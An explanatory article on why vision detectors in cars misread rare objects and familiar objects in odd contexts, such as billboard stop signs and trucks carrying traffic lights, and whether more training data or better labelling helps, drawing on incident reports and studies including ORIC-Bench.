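# Why vision models misread road signs and other rare objects in unusual contexts, and whether more data helps

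## What are rare objects and unusual contexts, and how have cars misread them?

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance rely on cameras to identify what is on the road, because radar can measure the distance to a sign but can't read it. Software turns each image into a list of objects and their positions, such as a stop sign forty metres ahead. This mostly works on ordinary roads, but it works less well for rare objects and for familiar objects in unusual places. For example, a car may brake for a stop sign in an advertisement, or fail to detect a real one held by a school crossing guard.

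Some engineers expect these errors to fade as companies train their software on larger and more varied sets of images. Others doubt that any set can cover every odd scene, and want better-designed models, additional sensors, or software that reasons about the scene as a whole.

### How an object detector works

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. People first draw a box around every object of interest in a collection of images and write down its class. Training then adjusts the numbers until the network's boxes come close to the ones people drew.

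On the road, the network computes features at each position in the image (edges and colours, then larger patterns such as a red octagon) and proposes many boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class on its list. A clean-up step deletes any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class. A confidence threshold then removes boxes with low scores, and the rest go to the planner, the software that decides whether to brake or steer. A box's score often doesn't match the probability that it is correct, so far more than a tenth of the boxes that score 0.9 may be wrong.

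A detector can make two errors. It can report an object that isn't there, a false positive, or it can miss one that is, a false negative. Suppose a test set holds 100 images, four of which show one real stop sign each, and the detector returns five boxes with the label "stop sign", each in a different image:

| Score | What the box contains |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | a real sign |
| 0.90 | a real sign |
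| 0.80 | a stop sign on a billboard |
| 0.60 | a real sign in shadow |
| 0.30 | a red restaurant logo |

The fourth real sign hangs behind leaves, and the detector draws no box around it. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector finds three of the four real signs, so its true positive rate (the share of real cases that it flags, also called recall) is 75%. It raises a false alarm in one of the 96 images without a real sign, so its false positive rate (the share of ordinary cases that it flags by mistake) is about 1%. Precision, the share of boxes above the threshold that are correct, is also 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the billboard but also the sign in shadow, so the true positive rate drops to 50%. No threshold can keep that sign and drop the billboard, because the billboard has the higher score.

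Average precision summarizes the ranking as a number from 0 to 1. Each real sign contributes the precision at its place in the list, or zero if the detector never found it, and average precision is the mean of these values. Here that gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. A box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. In a test with thousands of ordinary signs, one billboard would hardly change the result, so a detector can score very well and still fail on every billboard.

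### What counts as rare

The long tail is the many kinds of objects and situations that are each rare but together common. If there are 10,000 such kinds and a car meets each one once every ten million kilometres on average, it meets one of them about every thousand kilometres.

One kind of rare object belongs to a class that most drivers seldom see, such as horse-drawn carriages. A detector with no category for carriages can only label one as something else or ignore it. In *Tesla Mistakes Horse and Buggy for Murderous Semi Truck*, Tangermann describes a video, apparently from near Zurich, in which a Tesla's display switches between wrong labels for a carriage, including a van with a pedestrian behind it and a lorry driving backwards.

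A stop sign behind leaves is a rare appearance of a common class. The detector's list of classes includes stop signs, and its training images contain plenty of them, but few look like this one.

A rare combination puts familiar things together in an unfamiliar way, such as a stop sign on a shirt. Many rare combinations involve a depiction, which is a picture of an object rather than the object itself. *3CSim* (2024), a set of test scenes for a driving simulator, includes a pedestrian in a stop-sign T-shirt and billboards with messages such as "Yield - to Fun". Real objects can also form rare combinations, such as working traffic lights carried on the back of a truck.

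Older catalogues of difficult driving scenes, or "corner cases", relied on human intuition about what is unusual, and one listed a traffic jam as an anomaly. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that BMW and Daimler sell automated driving systems that work only in traffic jams. They instead define rarity by the training data. An observation x with the correct label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the images and labels that the model saw in training. By this definition, a case stops being a corner case once engineers add examples of it to the training set.

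The definition is clear, but it fits rare combinations badly. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that doesn't take location into account. To such a model, a stop sign pictured on a billboard is like the thousands of stop signs it has already seen, so the car may brake for it even though the definition doesn't count this as a corner case.

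### Whether a sign is visible, and whether it applies

A car approaching a stop sign has to determine whether the sign is visible and whether it applies to the car at that moment. On most roads the two answers agree, so software that checks only for visibility usually works. The answers differ when the stop sign is pictured on a billboard and applies to nobody, or when a real sign faces a side road and doesn't apply to the car.

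Cars can also miss a real sign that applies to them when it is on a person instead of a post. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) includes a road test of three cars with driver assistance. Only one, a BMW, could read fixed stop signs, but it failed to identify a stop sign that a school crossing guard was holding. In almost half the instances, it classed the guard as a small stationary vehicle. The same study shows speed-limit stickers on the back of a lorry's trailer. Such stickers usually give the lorry's own limit, so a car behind can read the number correctly but wrongly treat it as the limit for itself.

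Whether a sign applies can change from one moment to the next. Futurism, a technology news site, described a Waymo robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) that stalled in front of a construction worker who was waving it on with one arm while pointing a stop sign at it. Better detection of stop signs would not have helped in that situation.

### The best-known incidents

On 14 April 2021 Andy Weedman, the owner of a Tesla Model 3, wrote on Twitter that his car "kept slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes it as a reminder to stop for school buses, with a stop sign beside a giant police officer. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that his follow-up video shows the car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance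 system, slowing from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road. Repeated stops at one spot are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a wrong entry in a stored map could in principle also cause them, and neither article mentions a drive with the billboard covered.

Weedman thought more training would fix the problem. Jalopnik's writer agreed that Tesla could probably train its cars to ignore stop signs on billboards, but worried that the cars would then ignore a real stop sign standing in front of a billboard.

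In June 2021, a Model 3 travelling at about 80 miles per hour displayed a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the vehicle ahead, as Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* recounts. The driver's second clip shows a truck carrying three traffic lights. This is the clearest of the famous cases because the footage shows both the display and the objects that caused the error. It is also the mildest, because the lights were switched off and the car never seemed to brake, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*. The system correctly detected traffic lights but displayed them as if they stood along the motorway.

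People drew opposite lessons from that clip. The mathematician Max Little wrote on Twitter that it showed why recording more data would probably never be enough for full autonomy. The blog post *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) presented it as a reminder that training data has to reflect reality, including trucks full of traffic lights.

In July 2021 Jordan Nelson posted footage of his Tesla showing a yellow traffic light on its display whenever a low, yellowish moon came into view. He said the car kept trying to slow down. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reported that another owner replied with a video of the same thing. The display is decent evidence that the software mistook the moon for a traffic light. The slowing is less certain, and one reply in Telangana Today's *Tesla’s self-driving autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow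 light* (2021) asked whether the car was obeying a 55 mph limit. The moon is a common object, but its colour was unusual, as was its position where a traffic light might hang.

The T-shirt is the only one of these cases that anyone tested on purpose. In 2024 Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, put on a shirt with a large stop sign, stepped out from behind parked cars and filmed Waymo's robotaxis stopping for him. Viewers objected that a car should stop for anyone who seems about to walk into the road. Carr then repeated the test from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four further trials, according to the motoring journalist Mulach. They drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. The car-news site Carscoops reported mixed results at night.

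The pavement trials make it less likely that the cars were reacting to a man stepping into traffic, and the effect of hiding the shirt suggests they were reacting to its print. The reports don't describe a control in which the same man stands at the same kerb in a plain shirt, with a count of how many cars stop. Four trials are also very few, and Carr chose which footage to publish. He thought the cars took him for a construction worker holding a sign. That is plausible, because a Waymo spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs said the company teaches its vehicles to respond to hand signals and construction signs. If Carr is right, the cars misjudged whether the sign applied, and most people would say they erred on the side of caution.

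### How far the evidence goes

None of the reports on these four cases includes a manufacturer's account of the cause. The videos can show that an error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because drivers don't post clips of the thousands of billboards their cars pass without stopping.

Other incidents have better support. Soon after Tesla's cars began responding to traffic lights and stop signs in 2020, an owner filmed his car slowing for a Burger King sign, and Business Insider reports that Tesla fixed this in a later update. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that Li Auto investigated a highway crash in Hubei province and concluded that its L9 Pro had mistaken a truck pictured on a billboard for a real truck parked ahead. The car braked and the vehicle behind ran into it. A year earlier, a Li Auto L7 had made an emergency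 stop for a picture of a runner. According to The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car*, only the top version of the L9 has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It is therefore unclear whether the car in the crash had one.

The newer stories vary widely in quality. In early 2026 John McDermid, a software expert at York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of film actors on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* blames Waymo in its headline but later acknowledges that McDermid named neither the company nor the date. The film came out in 2015, so the incident may be a decade old.

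In an October 2026 crash in Tallinn, a Starship delivery robot crossed against a red light, a bus braked hard and up to nine passengers were hurt. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* adds that a light sensor was faulty, which makes the cause harder to identify. Aaviksoo told the news agency dpa, in a report carried by Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), that the company's robots had crossed the same junction successfully more than 4,000 times. Those crossings evidently did not cover every way the signals there could look.

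Driver-assistance systems also make mistakes around ordinary signs. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a death in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a real stop sign while its driver assistance was on. Knowing that the system was on isn't enough to determine whether it failed to detect the sign or detected it and didn't stop. But the risk of such deaths is a reason for engineers to tolerate some needless braking.

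Researchers who want to know why a car stopped can rebuild the scene in a simulator. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) did this for the billboard and for the truck with its traffic light. It treats both as semantic anomalies, which are scenes made of familiar parts whose unusual combination misleads the system as a whole. The car received the locations of the genuine signs and lights from the simulator. YOLOv8, a standard detector, looked for any others, and a simple rule-based planner obeyed every sign and light from either source. If the car stops beside a poster on an empty road, it does so because YOLOv8 detected a sign or light that wasn't genuine.

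## Why does a detector treat a picture of a stop sign as a stop sign?

Whether YOLOv8 made a mistake on those simulated posters depends on how stop signs were labeled in its training images. During training, a high stop-sign score lowers the network's error where an annotator (a person who labels images) drew a stop-sign box, and raises it everywhere else. This procedure doesn't record whether a road authority put up the sign or whether drivers have to obey it. If annotators boxed every red octagon with the word STOP on it, including those on billboards, a high score for a stop sign pictured on a billboard is correct.

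### Why more of the same labels doesn't help

Suppose the network can't distinguish printed octagons from real ones, so it gives them all the same score p for "stop sign". If a fraction q of the octagons in the training set are labeled "stop sign", then their average cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q.

If annotators boxed the printed signs too, the share of octagons labelled as stop signs, q, is 1, and training pushes the score towards 1. If they left the printed signs unlabelled, and one octagon in a thousand is printed, q is 0.999 and a stop sign printed on a billboard still scores 0.999. Ten times as many images with the same mix would not change q.

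The network can distinguish a printed stop sign from a real one only if it also uses what surrounds the octagon, such as a billboard's frame. Detectors can do this because the features at one position draw on a wider part of the image. Training then moves the score for a framed octagon towards the share of framed octagons labelled as stop signs. That share is close to 0 if annotators consistently left printed signs unlabelled, and close to 1 if they consistently labelled them. Extra pictures of billboards can therefore correct the error or reinforce it, depending on the annotators' instructions.

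### How datasets label depictions

Annotators can handle a picture of an object in several ways:

| What annotators do with a printed sign | A high stop-sign score in training | A stop-sign detection in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Box it as a real sign | lowers the error | counts as correct |
| Leave it unlabelled | raises the error | counts as a false positive |
| Mark it as a region to ignore | has no effect | doesn't count |
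| Give it a separate class | raises the error, if training uses the class | can count as a false positive |

Mapillary, a platform for street-level photos, has one of the more detailed schemes for labelling signs. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) describe 100,000 images from around the world, about 52,000 of them fully annotated. They warn that advertisements, banners and billboards are easy to confuse with signs. Their annotators could give each box any of six attributes: occluded, ambiguous, out-of-frame, included (part of a bigger sign), exterior (containing other signs) and dummy (something that looks like a sign but isn't one, such as a car sticker or a reflection). None of the eight other sign datasets in their comparison has such attributes.

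A stop sign on a billboard and a speed-limit sticker on a lorry's trailer both seem to fit the description of a dummy. A spare stop sign in the back of a road-repair truck doesn't, because it is a real sign. None of the six attributes records whether a sign applies to the car that took the photo. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* says traffic lights have the same problem, because common driving datasets such as BDD100K don't separate working lights from ones a car should disregard.

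A dummy label also affects a detector only if training uses it. Ertler and colleagues count 85,122 ambiguous signs but give no count of dummies, and they don't explain whether they trained their own detector on dummies as signs, as background or not at all. Their annotators started with boxes drawn by an existing detector, and 52% of the final boxes came from these. If that detector had boxed a picture of a sign on a billboard, an annotator had to notice and correct the error.

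They do have some evidence that more varied data helps. They trained one detector on Mapillary Vistas, an older set of 20,000 street images, and another on the new dataset first and then on Vistas. When each detector's threshold was set so that 80% of its boxes were correct, the detector trained on both datasets found 67% of the signs and the other found 61%. They also report that it confused fewer billboards and other flat objects with signs, but they show only example images and don't count the errors. Mistaking a plain rectangular billboard for a sign is also a different error from detecting a sign pictured on a billboard.

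### What happens with pictures of people

Pedestrian datasets offer better measurements because cities are full of pictures of people. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) labels more than 238,000 people in about 47,300 images from 31 European cities. It puts depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, in a separate class, and counts a pedestrian detection on either as an error.

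Clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things that the study's best detector, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN, mistook for people. As its score threshold rose and false alarms fell from six per image to about one per 250 images, depictions and reflections made up a growing share of those that remained. The study plots this share but gives no figures for it. Stricter thresholds therefore removed other errors faster than they removed depictions and reflections, so many of these must have had very high scores.

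*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) uses a more lenient rule. Annotators searched 5,000 images for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and marked them as regions to ignore. Training doesn't use these regions as examples of background, and testing doesn't count detections there as mistakes. A detector that boxes every person on a poster therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that boxes none. Ignoring a region makes sense when a crowd is too dense to tell individuals apart, but ignoring posters hides the detector's errors.

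Wrong labels on lookalikes can make a detector much worse. Braun and colleagues tested this by adding false labels to the training data. With the original labels, the log-average miss rate was 9.4%. This is the share of people the detector misses, averaged over nine thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. They then found 11,000 places where a half-trained detector had wrongly reported a person with a high score, and labelled them all as pedestrians. This added one false label for every ten real ones and raised the miss rate to 12.7%. Adding twice as many false labels at random places left it at 9.4%.

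Doubling the training set would lower the miss rate by an estimated 1.8 points or about that, little more than half of the increase caused by the 11,000 false labels. Those labels covered anything that resembled a person, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of posters alone. It suggests, though, that a company could lose much of the benefit of a larger dataset if its rules for labeling lookalikes are careless.

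### What one camera can work out from size

A billboard's stop sign may be several times as wide as a real one, which looks like an easy way to tell them apart. But a single image doesn't show how wide an object is. An object of width W at distance Z covers w = f × W / Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling both the width and the distance leaves w unchanged. With f = 2,000, three very different objects look equally large:

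| Object | True width | Distance | Width in the image | Width after the car drives 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 0.75 m | 30 m | 50 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Print on a shirt | 0.30 m | 12 m | 50 pixels | 86 pixels |
| Sign on a billboard | 3 m | 120 m | 50 pixels | 52 pixels |

All three span an angle of about 1.4 degrees. Software that assumes every stop sign is 75 cm wide would calculate that each is 30 m away, so it could try to stop the car 90 m short of the billboard.

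The last column shows how the car's movement resolves the ambiguity. If the car drives a distance d towards a stationary object and the object's image grows from w₁ to w₂ pixels, the object was d × w₂ / (w₂ − w₁) away at the start. For the real sign that is 5 × 60 / 10, or 30 m. The estimate is rough for distant objects. An error of one pixel in w₂ would put the billboard anywhere from about 85 to 220 m away, but even 85 m is clearly too far for a sign of normal size to look that large.

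The point where an object meets the ground is another cue to its distance. On a flat road, with the camera 1.5 m up, the base of a post 30 m away appears 100 pixels below the horizon, while the base of a billboard 120 m away appears only 25 pixels below it. Parked cars can hide the base, and hills make the calculation inaccurate. Lidar, radar or a second camera can measure distance more directly, and a map can list the locations of real signs.

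Braun and colleagues say that false detections of people can be removed by checking whether the detected person stands on the ground plane and has a physically plausible height. They also suggest tracking, which means following a detection from frame to frame. In earlier work they cite, tracking cut false alarms by up to 37%. It mainly removes false detections caused by objects at different distances that happen to line up, because they stop lining up as the car moves. A poster looks much the same in every frame, so tracking would probably not remove it.

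These measurements don't help much with a life-size picture of a stop sign, because the picture is as wide as a real sign at the same distance. Depth can distinguish a person from a flat poster of a person, but a real stop sign is as flat as a picture of one. The remaining cues are in the surroundings, such as a post below the sign, an advertiser's frame around it or a face above it.

### Why confidence and novelty can miss a semantic anomaly

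Under the definition in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, a semantic anomaly must be made of familiar parts. An elephant on the motorway doesn't fit this definition well because the elephant itself is unfamiliar to a driving system. The combination of those parts also has to matter for the task. A stop sign on a billboard can mislead a car, but it wouldn't affect software that only measures billboard sizes.

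Engineers often guard against strange inputs with an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that warns when an input looks unlike the training data or when the model is unsure of it. A monitor that checks for low confidence would miss the billboard in the calculation above, which scored 0.999. Better calibration, meaning scores that match how often the boxes are correct, wouldn't change this. If 999 of every 1,000 such octagons are real signs, 0.999 is a well-calibrated score for a network that can't tell real signs from pictures of them. The high-scoring posters in EuroCity Persons show the same weakness in real images.

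Checking for novelty can fail too, because each part of the scene has a close match in ordinary driving. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) divided each simulated camera image into 256 patches. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, turned every patch into a list of numbers, which their monitor compared with the numbers for patches from ordinary drives. Scenes with a stop sign on a billboard scored close to normal ones. The simplest version of the monitor flagged 4% of the frames that showed such a sign and raised false alarms on 41% of the frames that didn't. Patches of vegetation and unusual buildings often triggered it.

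The collection of ordinary scenes was small, and a larger one would probably reduce the false alarms. But it would also contain more real stop signs that look like the one on the billboard. The monitor can still catch a semantic anomaly by luck if the scene contains an unfamiliar object. In some scenes with traffic lights on a truck, it reacted only to the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, because the ordinary drives didn't include one.

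### Is the detector at fault?

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* argues that such failures are the fault of the system as a whole, which doesn't account for how the objects in a scene relate to each other, rather than of any single component. The detections are "arguably" correct, since the billboard does show a stop sign and the truck does carry traffic lights, and cars should normally obey stop signs and traffic lights.

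Whether the detector is at fault depends on what engineers trained it to report. Suppose they train it with separate classes for "stop sign" and "picture of a stop sign", and it labels the billboard "stop sign". The scene and the car's behaviour are the same as before, but the detector has now made an ordinary classification error, and the planner responded correctly to the label it received.

The researchers who made this claim partly acknowledge the problem. They used only ordinary scenes to test how well monitors catch a detector's errors, because it was ambiguous whether detecting a pictured stop sign counts as an error. Their own monitor also uses OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a text phrase names. It has separate phrases for objects on billboards and objects elsewhere. In one scene, OWL-ViT labelled a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard,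 which the researchers call an object detection error. So they do count confusing real and pictured signs as an error when the detector has a label for each.

It is less clear how well separate classes would work. Braun and colleagues suggest training on depictions and reflections as extra classes, but they didn't test it. In a similar experiment, they counted cyclists labelled "pedestrian" as errors. A detector trained only on pedestrians had a miss rate of 11.0%, and adding a class for riders lowered it to 10.3%. The gain is modest, and telling printed signs from real ones is probably harder, because they may differ only in their surroundings, while a cyclist's bicycle is usually visible.

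Separate classes for pictures wouldn't help with the truck, because its traffic lights were real. A detector should label them as real, and another part of the system has to work out that they don't control the road. Engineers could add classes for lights that aren't in service and signs that face a side road, but annotators would then have to judge each case from the whole scene. The claim of a system-level fault is therefore stronger for the truck than for the billboard, where the cause may just be a missing class.

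Adding that class would also create a more dangerous error. The researchers suspected that OWL-ViT mislabelled the real stop sign because the simulator's lighting made the background look like a flat panel. A car that acted on that label would have driven straight past the sign.

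## Why are real objects missed where they seldom appear?

Surroundings may have caused OWL-ViT to misidentify the kind of stop sign, and they can also cause a detector to miss a real object. A detector that would find a sign at a junction may miss it halfway along a motorway because it gives the sign too low a score there.

### How surroundings become evidence

Stop signs usually stand at junctions, beside the road and above the height of a car. A network that learns these regularities makes fewer errors in training, especially on signs that are small, blurred or half hidden. It learns them without being programmed to, because training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the labels.

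Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a shape is a stop sign equal the prior odds (the odds before looking closely, which depend on the place) multiplied by the strength of the evidence from its appearance. Suppose a distant red shape has an appearance that is 20 times as common among stop signs as among other red things. At a junction, where the prior odds are 1 to 10, the odds become 20 to 10, so the shape is probably a stop sign, at 2 to 1. On a motorway, where the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the odds for the same shape become 20 to 1,000, which is 50 to 1 against a stop sign.

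A network doesn't carry out this multiplication explicitly, but training moves its scores towards the same answers. Using the place usually helps, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 80% of stop signs and 4% of other red shapes have this appearance:

| Place | Stop signs | Stop signs that look like this | Other red shapes | Other shapes that look like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 1,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 400 |
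| Elsewhere | 100 | 80 | 100,000 | 4,000 |

A detector that ignores location and reports every such shape finds 880 signs and raises 4,400 false alarms. A detector that reports them only at junctions finds 800 signs and raises 400 false alarms. Recall drops only from 80% to 73%, while precision rises from 17% to 67%, so the second detector would score much better on most tests. But it misses all 100 signs away from junctions.

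Whether a car should stop also depends on how much harm each error does. If missing a sign does more than 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop even when the odds are 50 to 1 against the shape being a sign. At those odds, it would stop for 50 other red shapes for every real sign.

Surroundings matter less as the view improves. Once the car is close enough for appearance alone to favour "stop sign" by 100,000 to 1, the overall odds are 100 to 1 in favour even on the motorway, though there may be little time left to brake.

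### What happens when researchers change the background

Most experiments on backgrounds use classifiers, which name the main object in an image without drawing a box around it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They trained classifiers on photos with the object removed, and these still got about 40–50% of the test images right, compared with 11% for random guessing.

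They also cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on backgrounds from a random class than on backgrounds from the object's own class. Pasting can't explain this gap, because both sets of images were pasted. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since they could choose from many backgrounds for each object.

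Photos from wildlife cameras can test the effect of background without pasting objects into new scenes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photos from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photos taken on other days at those locations and at nine new ones. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the kinds of animals were the same.

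Cropping the photos to the animals brought the error rates to 8% in old places and 20% in new ones, shrinking the gap from 22 points to about 11. Some of the remaining gap may come from background, since a rectangular crop still includes some background, but lighting and camera type also varied between locations. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps in old and new places alike.

Finding the animals was less of a problem than naming them. A Faster R-CNN detector had a mean average precision of about 0.77 at familiar locations and 0.70 to 0.71 at new ones. The difference almost disappeared when the detector had several frames of the same animal to choose from. Researchers still use these photos to test recognition in unfamiliar regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

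### The elephant in the living room

The best-known demonstration on detectors is *The Elephant in the Room* by Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018). They pasted an elephant into a photo of a living room and moved it around. In many positions a strong detector of the time missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and relabelled a chair as a couch, even where the elephant didn't touch them.

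We can't tell from this experiment whether the detector missed the elephant because elephants don't belong in living rooms or for some other reason. Pasting leaves abrupt edges that real photos don't have, and the pasted object can hide parts of others. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new positions within the same photo, so the combination of objects was not new, and still got strange errors.

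The counts suggest that the pasted object causes much of the disruption by hiding other objects. Over 29 images, it substantially changed the detection of the original objects at about 21% of positions. Counting only cases in which it covered none of those objects gives 4.5%.

They showed more directly how surroundings affect a decision, using an image of a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This is only one image, but the detector's label for it depended on pixels outside the cat, and even outside its box.

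ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, measured a broader problem than unusual context alone. Its makers wanted photos with fewer of the usual biases of image collections, and they found that leading classifiers did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet, as *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) recounts. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet classifiers learn from photos of individual objects, which could by itself explain the drop on ObjectNet's more cluttered scenes.

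### Errors increase as the scene becomes less related

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how well objects fit their scenes. They used software to paint over the original object in each of 1,137 scenes, then pasted in objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They compared accuracy on objects closely related to the original with accuracy on unrelated objects.

Bersch and colleagues used the classifiers themselves to measure how related two classes are. The last layer of a classifier holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each class. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way. The team rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers.

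All 35 models tested were less accurate when the object and scene were less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 points from the most related pairs to the least related. The decline remained after controlling for the object's size and position and for the particular scene and object. In a separate sample, it also remained after controlling for the visible edges of the pasted object. Because of these controls, the result is much stronger evidence than the elephant example that context affects accuracy.

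Two details limit how far this finding applies to roads. Accuracy didn't show the same steady decline when distance was measured on a dictionary-like tree of word meanings, so the scenes people find odd may not be the ones where models make mistakes. In some scenes, more often those with human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

They also looked inside one model, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them into one answer. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer didn't. The correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same images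 they had used to choose the rule. In most of the extra errors in unrelated scenes, few patches pointed to the correct object at all.

### The ORIC benchmark

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture, make similar errors. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show one example where GPT-5 overlooks a train in an office and another where it reports a ball that isn't there on a baseball field. They explain both errors in the same way as the odds example, with expectations about the scene determining the answer when the visual evidence is weak.

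In a pilot study, researchers started with 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE, an existing benchmark. Half asked about an object in the image and half about one that wasn't there. The researchers then changed the object named in each question but kept the image and the correct answer. For example, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle at the same baseball field.

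They scored the answers with macro F1. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", here on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing at random gives about 50. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the new ones:

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 |
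| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |

They then built a larger test, ORIC-Bench, from 1,000 photos in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. For the 1,000 questions whose answer is "yes", they considered only the smaller half of the objects in each photo. From these, they chose objects that GPT-5 guessed were absent when it was given the names of the larger objects but not the image. For the 1,000 questions whose answer is "no", they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose absent objects that would suit a similar scene.

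| Model | Macro F1 on POPE | Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench | Present objects found | Absent objects correctly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 71% | 89% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 92% | 55% |
| OWLv2 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 63% | 81% |

The last two are open-vocabulary detectors. Their totals are almost equal, but they fail in opposite ways. OWLv2 missed 37% of the objects that were present, while Grounding DINO missed 8% but reported 45% of the absent objects as present. Both used a confidence threshold of 0.25, and a different threshold would change the balance between the two errors. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 missed 29% of the present objects, though newer models may do better.

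### Does context alone cause the drop?

Li and colleagues argue that because the images are identical, the drop in the pilot must come purely from the mismatch between object and scene. But the object in the question changes, and some objects are harder to recognize than others in any scene. A baseball bat in a player's hands may be easier to see than a vehicle in the background. In another pair, the object changed from a truck to a sheep, and the image contained a cow. A model that answers "yes" to the sheep question may simply have confused two similar animals.

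The pilot is also small. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 49 correct answers out of 50 to 30, which is far too large a drop to be chance, but with 50 questions the margin of error on the second result is about 14 percentage points either way. Two of the printed scores also can't be right, though correcting them would hardly change the result. Macro F1 can't be higher than accuracy when there are equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, yet InternVL3-9B has an accuracy of 56% and a macro F1 of 58, and GPT-5's scores have a smaller error of the same kind.

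ORIC-Bench is a better basis for an estimate, though the objects present in its images are smaller than those in POPE. About 45% count as small and 14% as large, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. Li and colleagues report recall for each size, so the effect of size can be estimated separately. If GPT-5 had kept its POPE recall for each size, the smaller objects in ORIC-Bench would have lowered its overall recall from about 88% to 85%, but its actual recall was 71%. By the same calculation, size accounts for about 3 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's roughly 14-point drop.

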